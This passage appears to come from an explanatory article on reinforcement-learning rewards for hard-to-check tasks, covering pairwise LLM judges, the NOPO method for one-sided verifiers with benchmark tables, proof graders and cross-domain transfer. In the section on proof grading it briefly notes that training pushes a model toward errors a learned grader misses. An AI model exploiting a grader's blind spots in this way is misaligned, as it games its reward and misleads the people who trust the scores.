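A judge who can't define a good story may still be able to say which of two is better. *Writing-Zero* (Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons for writing tasks. As Cai and colleagues describe it, a generative reward model compares two responses, writing out its assessment, and the result is the reward for reinforcement learning.

When DeepSeek-V3 compared responses for R1's helpfulness reward model, it was instructed to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, correct any mistakes, and choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Writing an answer first should help the judge detect factual errors, but it may also make the judge undervalue a response whose strengths are missing from its own answer.

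A preference for one style can spread through much of what the model writes, as the ominous tone did in Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment. The model can easily lose the variety that makes writing hard to check, because each story can win its own comparison while the whole collection becomes monotonous.

Pairwise judging doesn't require demonstrations, since both responses can come from the model in training. The judge then applies only its own standards and whatever human preferences its developers trained into it. RARO instead put a human poem in every pair, so its critic could compare the model's work with a human example.

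### Checks that can only find mistakes

A program can reject a sonnet for having thirteen lines, but it can't tell whether a fourteen-line sonnet is good. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study checks like this, which are reliable only when they reject a response. They tried running programs on a few public test cases, applying basic rules to logic puzzles, and having a model look for errors in its own mathematics. The table shows how these checks performed on responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training.

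| Check | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accepted responses that were wrong | Share of wrong responses that the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Rules for logic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Model checking its own olympiad answers | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

GRPO would reinforce every accepted logic solution, although nearly three-quarters of them are wrong. Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, never rewards an accepted response. It only makes rejected ones less likely, with a push in proportion to

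2 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the log-probability of the response under the current model minus its log-probability under a reference model. The push is 1 when the two models agree. By the time βΔ has fallen to −3, it is only about 0.1, so training stops suppressing a response that has already become unlikely.

Making a wrong answer less likely must make other answers more likely, and a rejection doesn't show which ones those should be. NOPO therefore multiplies the penalty on wrong answers by the share of attempts in the group that passed the check. If 4 of 16 passed, the penalty is a quarter of its full size. If none passed, the model learns nothing from that question, because it has produced no plausible alternative.

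The table compares the methods on CodeContests, where the researchers had complete tests for measuring the results.

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts | Solved in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With many attempts, NOPO solved problems that the original model didn't, so reliable rejections can broaden what a model can do. With only one attempt, it barely improved on the original model, and it scored slightly lower on another programming test, LiveCodeBench.

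This trade-off limits NOPO where verifiers are missing, because finding the correct attempt among 512 requires the complete check that the method was meant to avoid. The experiments also covered only programs, puzzles and mathematics. These tasks have right answers, which were needed to measure the last column even if the training didn't use them, so the same measurement couldn't be made for essays.

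NOPO uses no demonstrations. Instead, someone has to write rules or tests, which cover only the parts of a standard that people can already put into words.

### How proofs became checkable

Some tasks that lack a verifier get one later. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues still treated proofs as uncheckable in February 2026. By then, other researchers had found two ways around this problem.

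One way to reward proofs is to have the model write them in a formal language that a proof checker can read. Xu and colleagues include formal proof checkers among the verifiers that are effectively sound and complete, meaning they accept all correct answers and no wrong ones. They cite *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which Hubert and colleagues published in *Nature*. The other way is to grade proofs written in ordinary language. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward another for writing them.

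A grader reads the original problem and proof, which avoids the risk of a mistranslated formal statement, but it is a learned judge and can miss errors. The Qwen3 model that checked its own olympiad answers missed seven in eight of the wrong ones, and an 8-billion-parameter version did slightly worse. A much stronger grader should catch more, but training would still push a model toward errors the grader misses.

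Proofs were also a favourable case because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, so researchers only had to find a way to apply that standard automatically. Readers don't share a standard for essays, so better checking tools won't settle what makes an essay good.

### Does reasoning carry over?

The lack of verifiers would matter less if reasoning learned from checked answers made a model better at everything else. Zhou and colleagues report relevant MMLU-Pro scores for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

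| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | All subjects | Law | Philosophy | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.8% | 25.1% | 34.7% | 38.3% |
| Trained on checked mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 51.2% | 30.5% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| Trained on questions from many fields (General-Reasoner) | 58.7% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 47.8% |

Training on mathematics seems to have helped in law, philosophy and history, though training on a wider range of questions helped more. However, the model trained on mathematics scored 52.0% on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, below the base model's 59.5%. Some of these changes may therefore come from how the models present their answers.

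Transfer also seems possible in the opposite direction, from other subjects to mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues removed all the mathematics from VeriFree's training data, the trained model still improved on mathematics tests. This suggests that some of what models learn is common to many subjects. But all of these tests have right answers, so they don't show that training on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones.

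The intermediate versions of R1 provide more direct evidence. DeepSeek added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems between two of these versions, Dev1 and Dev2. The ArenaHard score fell by about 4 points, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of general requests, rose from 50.1 to 55.8. DeepSeek concludes that this training had "limited influence" on tests of user preference. Both scores rose far more in R1's last stage, when the rewards also covered general requests.

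Transfer can fail even between similar tasks. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on CodeContests with only the public tests as its reward. The trained model solved slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts than the original on two other sets of programming problems, and slightly more on a third. The incomplete tests may partly explain the declines, because NOPO used the same tests and improved results on all three sets.

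Developers can also train on both kinds of task at once. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used checked answers for problems with definite solutions and rubric scores for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone, which suggests that reasoning learned from checked answers does not transfer fully to open-ended work.
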